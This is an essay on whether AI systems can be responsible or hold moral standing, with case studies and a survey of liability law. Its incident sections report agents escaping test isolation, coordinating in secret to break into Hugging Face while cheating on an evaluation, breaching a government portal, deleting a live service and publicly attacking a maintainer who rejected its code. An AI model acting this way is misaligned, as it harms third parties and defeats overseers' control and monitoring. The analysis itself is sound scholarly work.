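- Having the right to blame others. A man who is always late has little right to reproach a colleague for lateness, but others may still blame him for his own. A four-year-old can fairly protest that her father broke a promise, even though nobody yet holds her fully to hers.
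- Being able to ask for forgiveness and receive it. Nobody can hold this position without being open to blame, since there would be nothing to forgive. But a widow may blame her dead husband for gambling away their savings, and even forgive him, although he can't ask her to.

An AI system might also hold some of these positions in a moral community without the others. Gogoshin (2021) points out in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that List thinks an AI system could be responsible, but that feasible ones lack the consciousness that would earn them all the protections people have. A system that could suffer but couldn't understand a complaint would be more like an injured dog, which we should help but can't blame. Smith's requirement that an apologiser have the standing to accept blame doesn't address whether a system is owed help or protection.

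### Demands that go both ways

Stephen Darwall's account implies that being open to blame and having the right to blame are more closely connected than these examples suggest. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he discusses someone standing on your foot. You could get him to see that your pain is bad, which would give anyone able to stop it a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he move, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because one person addresses it to another.

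His argument about accountability begins much as Watson's does, but goes further:

1. To blame someone is to address a demand to them, which is different from threatening or training them.
2. Anyone who addresses a demand assumes that the other person can accept it as legitimate and hold themselves to it.
3. People who hold themselves to a moral demand are making that demand of themselves, with the same authority as anyone else.
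4. So whoever is accountable shares the authority to make moral demands, including demands on those who blame them.

An obvious objection is that a private must answer to a sergeant but can't give the sergeant orders. Darwall can reply that the private lacks the authority of rank but has a more basic authority as a person. If he didn't, the sergeant could force him to obey but couldn't put him under an obligation. A man who is always late also has this basic authority, though he has lost the right to complain when others are late.

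If the firm only cuts the coding agent's permissions, the firm makes no demand of it, so Darwall's argument doesn't apply. If the bakery's owner blames the agent in Darwall's sense, she has to accept that it could fairly blame her too, say for mislabelling her own folder. Many people who scold chatbots would find that absurd. This suggests they are venting or trying to get better output, though it doesn't prove that no AI system could have the authority to blame. Attributionists such as Talbert would resist the argument, since they think we can blame even psychopaths.

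### Keeping score

Robert Brandom has a similar picture of conversation in general. As Fenoglio summarises it, asserting something means undertaking a commitment, and understanding an assertion means keeping track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Brandom calls this tracking "scorekeeping".

Suppose the firm's employee tells the bakery's owner that her records are safe. She can now hold him to other claims too, such as that the folder exists and that she could open it tomorrow. If she asks how he knows, he has to back up his statement or withdraw it. If the folder turns out to be missing, she will want more than his word next time. He also keeps track of her statements, and may remind her that she said she had paper copies.

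Fenoglio argues that when a language model writes the same sentence, only the human side keeps score. He calls this "asymmetric communication" and gives three conditions that define it:

- Only the human who receives the output enforces standards of correctness.
- Only humans bear commitments and accountability. If someone acts on an output, the consequences attach to the people who endorsed and deployed it.
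- An output's standing depends entirely on what people do with it. If nobody reads it, it has none, and if someone reads and rejects it, it counts only as a rejected move.

Fenoglio thinks a more capable model only makes it easier to forget these conditions. He says the same of agents, and discusses a security incident in July 2026 that began when OpenAI was evaluating its models. The models reached their goal through a chain of exploits nobody had foreseen, and went beyond their intended limits before anyone stepped in. He thinks this shows that delegated work can proceed faster than people can oversee it, but not that accountability has moved to the machine, because people had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary, and human institutions answered for the breach.

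Fenoglio's criterion is whether a system holds a position in a practice, not what it can do. A person may know everything a notary knows, but she isn't a notary until somebody appoints her. Likewise, a model might track every claim in a conversation and catch every contradiction without having any commitments of its own. To have them, it would also need a place in the practice of challenge and sanction that, for Fenoglio, turns a report into a commitment. He rules out only that a system could gain such a place through its own abilities, and leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

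This makes Fenoglio's conclusion more modest than it first appears. If a position depends on human practices, the three conditions describe what people do now, and people could change it. It also seems doubtful that current agents fail the condition about correctness, since they often tell users that an instruction contradicts an earlier one. Fenoglio would answer that such a correction has no standing until a person takes it up. But a junior clerk's correction may also achieve nothing until her manager accepts it, and she is still a participant. The important difference seems to be that she can lose her manager's trust or her job, so most of the argument rests on the condition about accountability.

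That condition is also hard to separate from a system's abilities. Suppose a software project gave an agent a permanent account, recorded its promises, let anyone challenge them, and cut its privileges whenever it broke one. The agent would have much of the position Fenoglio describes, but losing privileges might still mean nothing to it. Fenoglio is right that no test of ability can show that a system has standing, but a system would probably need some abilities to use its standing once people granted it.

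### Standing that grows from how we treat things

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh make standing depend more radically on human practice. They object to the usual approach of picking a property, such as consciousness, and asking which things have it, because philosophers disagree about which property matters and nobody can observe it directly in anyone else. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we meet others and have to respond to them before we know what they are. For Coeckelbergh, moral standing comes from the relations that people and other things are already in.

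In an earlier proposal that Gogoshin describes, Coeckelbergh applied similar reasoning to responsibility. We can't inspect other people's minds, so we treat them as responsible because of how they appear to us, and he thought we should treat robots the same way. John Danaher defends a similar view, "ethical behaviourism", which says that if a robot behaves in the ways that lead us to give other beings moral status, we ought to give it that status too. But Danaher's argument is about what counts as evidence of moral status, and he allows that mental states might be what ultimately matters.

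A family dog and a farm pig may have fairly similar minds, but the family mourns the dog and eats the pig. A supporter of relational accounts can cite this as evidence that standing comes from relationships. A critic will say that the family treats the pig unfairly, and that a theory of standing should explain why.

Products make this disagreement more pressing because companies design them to affect how people respond. The firm could give its agent a name, a face and a hesitant voice, and have it tell the bakery's owner that it keeps thinking about her records. If she then found herself forgiving it, a simple relational account would imply that the firm's design had made it something she could forgive. Gogoshin mentions the related danger that a machine could imitate pain to lure in and harm someone who wanted to help. A developer could also train a system to deny having any interests. If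 the system did have interests, people would ignore them, and the simple account would give no grounds for saying they were wrong.

Defenders can answer that other accounts face the same problem, since a developer can also train a system to claim to be conscious. But if consciousness is what matters, that claim may be false and we may be wrong to believe it. We couldn't make that kind of mistake if treatment were all that mattered. A better answer is that relations involve a shared history and shared institutions, which are harder to manufacture than one customer's reaction. A developer could still manufacture them, though, since a popular product can change the habits of millions of people.

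The account could add a test of whether people would go on treating the system this way if they knew how and why its makers had encouraged them to. Parents who learn that hormones contribute to their love for a baby don't stop loving the baby, but the bakery's owner might well take back her forgiveness after reading the firm's design brief. The test would exclude many cases in which a system gained its standing through simple tricks. However, anyone who adopts it has accepted that some ways of treating a thing are mistaken, so standing can't consist in treatment alone.

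### Is it enough to follow the rules?

Gogoshin also starts from human practice, but asks what people are responding to when they blame and praise each other. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him new reasons to apologise and do better, but breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend hadn't minded. The resentment also stings. If that works, the man keeps his next promise, and the friend usually can't tell whether he does so because he sees why promises matter or because he wants to avoid another scene.

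Gogoshin concludes that our practices of holding people responsible mostly train them to behave as moral rules require. These practices reward people for responding to approval and disapproval, and we can't use them to reliably detect anything deeper. The capacity they reflect is therefore that of following moral norms reliably. On this view, a robot with that capacity would be a responsible agent, and so a member of the moral community if responsibility is what membership requires. Disapproval wouldn't need to hurt the robot, because its design could make it follow norms, the way social pressure does for people. Gogoshin leaves open whether such robots are feasible, and denies that membership alone would entitle them to the protections people have.

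The weakest step in Gogoshin's argument is the move from what we can see to what we care about. A doctor who sees only a rash may still be treating an infection. People also revise their reactions when they learn more. For example, someone may feel less grateful to a helpful colleague after finding out that he wanted her job. Gogoshin accepts that we care about motives, but argues that we seldom ask about them when people behave well, and that the answers are unreliable when we do. This shows that we are bad at judging motives, but we could still be trying to judge them.

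The conclusion also fits poorly with how people assign blame. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity that makes people responsible. A robot that never does wrong would therefore clearly belong to the moral community, but the worst repeat offenders would not.

Gogoshin concedes that foreseeable robots can't feel guilty or be forgiven, and that blaming them could therefore turn them into scapegoats. A robot might apologise, make amends and promise to reform, at least as a performance, but the person it wronged might not be able to forgive what looked like a mere performance. The robot would then be open to blame but unable to complete the exchange that blame normally starts. Gogoshin suggests that other forms of accountability could fill this gap, and that we should also have them for people with similar limitations.

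### The agent that accused a maintainer of prejudice

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun claimed several of these positions in public. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free graphing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. By the agent's own measurements, the change made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human who understood the code to be involved in every contribution. The project had also reserved this task for new human contributors.

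The agent replied, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." It linked to a long post on its own website claiming that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), described the episode as a "public battle" against someone who had rejected the code "because I'm an AI agent". It advised readers, among other things, not to accept discrimination quietly.

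Some of what the agent wrote doesn't depend on its standing, such as its claim that the code is faster, which anyone can check. But by accusing Shambaugh of discrimination, the agent claimed that he owed it fair treatment and that it had the right to blame him for treating it unfairly. Even if he did owe it fair treatment, he had a good defence, because the task was meant partly to help newcomers learn. A human expert who took it would also have defeated that purpose.

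The agent then apologised in a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. It wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It said it would read projects' policies before contributing and keep its responses focused on the work. By apologising, the agent presented itself as open to blame, though it didn't ask for forgiveness in the post.

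Shambaugh's reply on the original request addressed the agent directly but also tried to manage its behaviour. He told the agent that its accusation was wholly inappropriate and would normally earn an immediate ban, but that he would extend it "grace". He also wrote that responsibility for an agent's conduct rests with whoever deployed it. He later explained that he had written the reply mostly to help future agents that might read it learn how to behave. Strawson would have recognised this as partly the objective attitude. Commenters on Shambaugh's explanation disagreed about the agent's apology. One said that the agent was taking responsibility after an emotional outburst, and others replied that chatbots aren't sentient. Anyone defending a relational account of moral standing would have to explain whose response counts.

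### Who wrote the claim to importance?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a social experiment. In a follow-up, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh published the file that set the agent's personality. The file begins, "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also includes instructions for the agent not to back down when it is right and not to let humans or AI intimidate it.

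This is a fairly plain case of manufactured standing. The agent spoke like a wronged contributor after reading a file that described it as important, and most people who saw the file would probably take the accusation less seriously. The operator may not have written all of the file, since it included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared or changed.

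It is also uncertain whether the agent acted alone. The operator said he neither told it to attack Shambaugh nor read the post before it appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called the attacker an "alleged AI agent".

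When the agent reported the negative feedback, its operator told it to act more professionally. That message may have prompted the apology as much as anything the maintainers wrote, so the agent's quick change of tone after meeting disapproval doesn't clearly support Gogoshin's view.

### Holding the agent to its apology

The agent kept part of its promise, in that Shambaugh knew of no further attacks. But the original post stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept sending code to other projects. According to its configuration file, it starts each session afresh and relies on its files for memory. The published file contains no record of the apology, though the agent may have kept a note elsewhere.

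Nobody was in a good position to insist on more. Shambaugh could complain, but the agent's operator could ignore him. The operator could have made the agent take the post down, but he stayed anonymous and kept it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder reported that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who called the apology half-hearted. Shambaugh asked him to shut the agent down, and it then became inactive on GitHub, which hosts the project's code.

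The project's moderators could exclude the agent, but that would not have bound it to its promise. Under Matplotlib's *Community management guide*, they should normally warn a user, then ban them temporarily, and ban them permanently only if the behaviour continues, but they may go straight to a ban if the user is an agent or bot. An agent is therefore not guaranteed the chance to reform that a warning gives a person. This seems reasonable while an operator can bring a banned agent back under another name, because the new account would lose nothing for the promises the old one broke.

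Other projects' rules avoid treating agents as contributors. NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting code on their own and requires a human to check and submit it. It also asks people not to let AI speak for them in discussions with developers. Under webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, the human contributor is always the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions about the work. These rules come close to Fenoglio's picture, but people chose them and could revise them. Rathbun's operator chose differently. When the agent told him someone had commented on its work, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

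## If the system cannot answer for a harm, who does?

NumPy and webpack can insist on an accountable human because somebody chose to send in each piece of code. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some of what machines do, no human can fairly answer. With an ordinary machine, he says, the operator answers for what it does as long as it works as the maker specified, and the maker answers if it is faulty. Either way, we pick the party that had control. Machines that learn upset this arrangement:

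1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So neither of them had enough control over some of the harm it does, and nobody else did either.
4. So nobody can fairly be held responsible for that harm.

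One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The maker can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation, and that it learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works and not a defect. Matthias thinks we won't give up machines like this, because simpler programs can't do the same work, so he thinks morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

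Step 2 fits the lift better than it fits most assistants, whose settings normally stay fixed after training, so a developer can test the same model that its customers will use. But Matthias also points out that people cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and can only infer it from tests. The developer of the bookkeeping firm's agent might know that it overrides an instruction once in 5,000 jobs, but not in which job it will do so next. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee against errors. His critics can reply that careful people act on such knowledge.

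### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that Sparrow rules out each candidate for responsibility in turn. The programmers could neither control nor predict what the weapon would do once it had learned from experience. The commander sent it out but didn't pick its targets. The weapon is capable enough that the decision was no longer theirs, but it has no inner life like ours and can't suffer a punishment, so it can't be responsible either. While Matthias had concluded that we must find a way to live with the responsibility gap, Sparrow concluded that we shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

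In 2016, John Danaher described a narrower problem, the "retribution gap". He cites psychological evidence that people have an innate desire to see wrongdoers punished. If a robot kills someone and no person deserves the blame, the desire has no proper target and would remain even if an insurer paid the family in full. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves punishment. He may well be right, but people who badly want to punish someone may still punish the wrong person.

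### Someone chose to use it

Johannes Himmelreich denies that there is a gap in the military case. The commander may not control a particular harm the weapon does, but she controls the risk of such harm because she decides whether to send the weapon. This is a good answer whenever the risk was unreasonable. The bookkeeping firm couldn't foresee that its agent would delete the bakery's folder that afternoon, but we can blame the firm for letting an agent delete files with no backup.

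Suppose instead that the firm had tested the agent for months, kept a backup, and made an employee approve each deletion, but a combination of faults that nobody had seen before still destroyed both the records and the backup. The firm controlled the risk and kept it low, so Himmelreich's point gives us no reason to blame it.

Tigard and Sebastian Köhler would probably call this an accident. Löhr writes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that both have suggested that standard examples of the gap are simply accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to hold anyone responsible. One of Matthias's own examples supports them. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, through taxes or insurance. If we can accept this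 when a person is steering, it is hard to see why it would threaten morality when software is steering.

A developer that sells an agent to a million customers can be fairly sure that some of them will lose files, so it can plan for losses that would be bad luck for a single bakery. That is a good reason for the developer to pay rather than the bakery, even if the developer took reasonable care and so isn't to blame.

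### Can someone volunteer?

Maximilian Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and argued in 2022 that people can close them at will. If you consent to an operation, you change what the surgeon may do to you just by saying so. Kiener thinks a person can likewise take responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, before or after it happens, and so become answerable for it. He rejected an earlier proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance.

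This is a modest claim, because someone can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. If the firm's owner tells the bakery she will answer for the deletion, she owes it an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. She is a bit like Williams's lorry driver, who visits the family although the death wasn't his fault.

The proposal has two practical weaknesses. If nobody comes forward to take responsibility, the gap stays open. Someone who does come forward may also lack access to the facts. A press officer who hasn't seen the logs can tell the bakery little about what happened, and may draw attention away from the people who can explain it.

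### An old dispute

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because its participants disagree, mostly without saying so, about what responsibility is. Some assume that a person first *is* responsible, because she has capacities such as control, and that this makes it appropriate to hold her responsible. Others follow Strawson, as Watson read him, and think that our practices of holding people responsible settle who is. Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by this difference:

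| | Believe in a gap | Deny a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities come first | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Practices come first | nobody they found | Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

(Danaher is among those who deny a gap because his missing target for punishment need not mean that responsibility is missing.)

The table helps explain why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other. Sparrow looks for someone with enough control and finds nobody, while Tigard thinks our practices can adapt to new technology, as they have adapted to many kinds of people. But the old dispute can't explain why Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree, since they agree that control is what matters. They differ over whether control of a risk is enough, and settling the nature of responsibility in general wouldn't answer that question.

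I also doubt the empty cell has to stay empty. Wallace thinks our practices of blame include norms of fairness. A community's practice could be to demand an answer for every serious harm, while its norms of fairness rule out everyone it might ask. It would then have a responsibility gap by the standards of its own practices.

Oimann and Tollon complain that most of the debate has discussed weapons and cars in general terms. They say that who is responsible may depend on what a particular system can do and where people use it.

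### What a chatbot promises

Löhr argues that chatbots create a gap of their own, even if the lift and the weapon don't. If I promise to mow your lawn, I owe it to you in particular, and if I don't do it, you can complain in a way that a stranger can't. If I tell you the bank is open on Sunday and it isn't, I owe you an apology or an excuse. Chatbots also produce sentences like these. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that agrees to turn on the oven at six but doesn't, so you come home to cold food. Alexa doesn't seem able to owe you anything, and Amazon can say that it sold you a device that is still learning and that works as advertised.

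Many philosophers answer that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for the company behind it. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If you order chocolate through Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you chocolate. But if Alexa tells you that the sun is shining when it is raining, he thinks it would be odd to hold Amazon to that claim. He concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to some chatbots or admit that they don't really assert or promise anything, which would leave us with no words for what they do. He prefers to extend the idea.

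The second option is easier to accept than he suggests. People say that the satnav told them to turn left, and when the road turns out to be closed, nobody wonders who broke a promise. We can use the word "told" without believing that the device made a commitment. And if Amazon didn't vouch for a remark about the weather, it doesn't follow that somebody else must have. Perhaps nobody did, and the user relied on it at her own risk.

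Löhr's argument is more troubling when the company invites people to rely on what the chatbot says. Suppose the developer advertises that its coding agent keeps its agreements, and the agent tells the firm that it will ask before deleting anything. If it then deletes files without asking, the developer can't fairly disown the promise. A company can always decide which of its product's statements it will vouch for, and courts can decide for it, as a Canadian tribunal did when it made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares. So it seems companies could close these gaps by being clearer about what they vouch for.

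### The nearest human

The opposite danger is that someone is held responsible who shouldn't be, or is held responsible for too much. Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and the company that built it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

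Medsker and Virmani (2026) give a recent example in *The accountability vacuum*. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. It deleted and rebuilt the whole live environment, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have stepped in once the agent started.

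The permissions probably were too broad, so Amazon's explanation may be true but incomplete. Amazon also had a rule that a second person must approve certain changes, and more senior people had either decided not to extend it to agents or overlooked the need to. Similarly, after a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the human driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A person in this position may deserve some of the blame, but once she has taken it, others may stop asking who designed a system that relied on her.

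Companies often respond to worries about accountability by putting a human "in the loop". Medsker and Virmani argue that this is real oversight only if the person knows why the agent is proposing an action and whether it can be undone, has time to think about it, and can stop it. If the firm's employee had to approve 400 deletions in one morning by clicking a box, his approval would protect the firm more than it protected the bakery.

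### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to exchange messages and get online, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

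This case resembles the ones Matthias had in mind in that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or foresaw how they would do it. But OpenAI's own account lists several things that people could have done differently. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what this meant. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had also left out protections that its customers get, and later found that ChatGPT's standard setup could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer.

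These estimates were made in hindsight by a company with an interest in showing that its new safeguards work. Still, they suggest that Himmelreich's distinction applies. OpenAI controlled the risk, although it didn't control the particular break-in, and it had had a warning. There was no responsibility gap at the company level, even if it is hard to say how much any one employee is at fault.

OpenAI disclosed its part quickly once it knew. Its security staff got an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. But Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had by then also gone to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent it was.

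The explanation came on 26 August and was unusually detailed. OpenAI published a long technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the groups' analysis concentrates on how the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack. But OpenAI had asked the groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the warning in late May. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did that week, but has to rely largely on OpenAI for what its staff had missed before then.

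As for repair, OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the damage, paused some of its training, and tightened the isolation of its tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These steps make a repeat less likely, but they don't make amends to Hugging Face, and OpenAI's post mentions no payment.

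There is also little sign of a sanction. The pause was expensive, but OpenAI imposed it on itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but that does not rule out carelessness.

### The Medicare files

OpenAI handled an earlier incident much worse. In June 2026, one of its internal agents was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It copied non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

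Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. On 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. In the meantime, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, about a week before the government received formal notice.

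On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying the company's response "was not good enough". He gave two reasons for the delay and the choice of address. The company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, staff saw it as a technical matter to raise with technical people.

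Kwon also mentioned the novelty of the situation, which is a weak excuse because three weeks before it documented the Medicare incident, OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents within a day or so of making the connection. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

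Unlike a written report, the hearing let members of parliament put their complaints to a person with the authority to speak for OpenAI, object to his reasons, and get commitments from him. This exchange resembles what Kiener describes, except that Kwon wasn't filling a responsibility gap, since OpenAI was at fault for at least the delay. Kwon said that OpenAI would in future notify those affected even before it fully understood what had happened. There is some evidence that it has changed. It told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

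The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident unacceptable, and the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but a formal penalty looks unlikely. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. But according to a November news report, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

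Australia now plans to make such reports compulsory. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had acknowledged they could choose whether to notify a victim. Under the plan, companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. OpenAI made a similar choice when it trained a model to confess without penalising it for what it confessed. A company that expects punishment for every admission has a reason to keep quiet, particularly when the victim might never find out, as in the Medicare case. But Hugging Face and Services Australia might reasonably want more than prompt notice, and protecting companies that report also gives them less reason to prevent the next incident.

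## What does the law now say when an AI system causes harm?

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full fare for flights there and back and applied within the week. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after the trip. It still didn't pay after an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

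Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that what it said was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in saying it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this led to a loss.

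Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", which he found remarkable. That summary is his own, though it is often attributed to the airline. He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The airline's argument would have been odd even about human staff, since companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers.

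The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in all with interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so the award was probably $10 too low.)

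The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so we don't know whether it used a language model. Rivers didn't have to consider how a careful company would test a chatbot, because the airline offered no evidence that it had taken care. A defendant with good test records would have a stronger case. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

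### Three routes to someone who can pay

The bakery's simplest claim is probably for breach of contract, if the bookkeeping firm agreed to look after its records. Without a helpful contract, the bakery has three main ways to hold a person or company liable.

One is negligence, which would require the bakery to prove that the firm or the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The bakery needs to know very little about language models to bring a claim against the firm, because it can ask who let the agent delete files and why there was no backup. A claim against the developer is harder because the developer had no dealings with the bakery,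 and many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Whether deleted data counts as damaged property or only as a financial loss varies from place to place.

To win a product liability claim, the bakery would have to prove a defect, but usually not carelessness. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a fault in how the particular item was made, a bad design, and inadequate warnings. The bakery might argue that a coding agent is badly designed if it can delete a folder without asking for confirmation, or that the developer should have warned customers that it sometimes overrides instructions. It would also have to show that the defect caused the loss. The kind of loss matters here too, because product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property.

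The last route is vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work. If the firm's employee was careless in setting up the job, the firm is liable. Its liability for what the coding agent does is much less clear, because the rule requires a wrong by someone legally capable of committing one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as "agents", the legal term for persons with authority to act for someone else.

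Oddly, this means a firm could reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software. If the firm took every reasonable precaution and a human clerk still carelessly deleted the bakery's records, the firm would have to pay, but it might not have to if the coding agent did the same thing. Some legal scholars would remove this difference by treating an AI system like an employee for this one purpose. In Moffatt, Rivers avoided the problem by treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own, but still had to find that the airline itself had been careless.

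### Why an opaque model makes proof difficult

A claimant in an ordinary civil case has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. If the bakery sued the developer, the developer would hold much of the evidence. A court can order the developer to disclose test results and logs, but the bakery would have to know what to ask for and pay an expert to interpret what it received. The agent's own explanation of why it deleted the folder is poor evidence, for the same reasons as with Replit's agent, and running the job again may not reproduce the deletion.

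Even perfect statistics may not be enough to prove causation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent overrides an instruction in 5 of every 10,000 jobs, and that the developer carelessly left out a safeguard that would have cut this to 2. The safeguard would have prevented three of every five such errors, so there is a 60% chance that it would have saved the bakery's records. If the court accepts this kind of evidence, the bakery has proved causation.

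Now suppose the safeguard would only have cut the rate from 5 to 3. The chance that it would have saved the records is 40%, so the bakery loses its case. Every other customer with the same evidence also loses, although the developer's carelessness caused two fifths of their losses. Witnesses can describe the individual causes of a human employee's error, but a rate may be the only evidence anyone has about the cause of a language model's error.

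Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The inference works because barrels seldom fall out of windows when people are careful. It works less well for a technology that makes occasional errors however careful its makers are. The bakery would do better to focus on lapses it can see, such as the missing backup, which is one reason deployers may be easier to sue than developers.

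### California's ban on one defence

California has passed a law against the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's case. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none and that it became law on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

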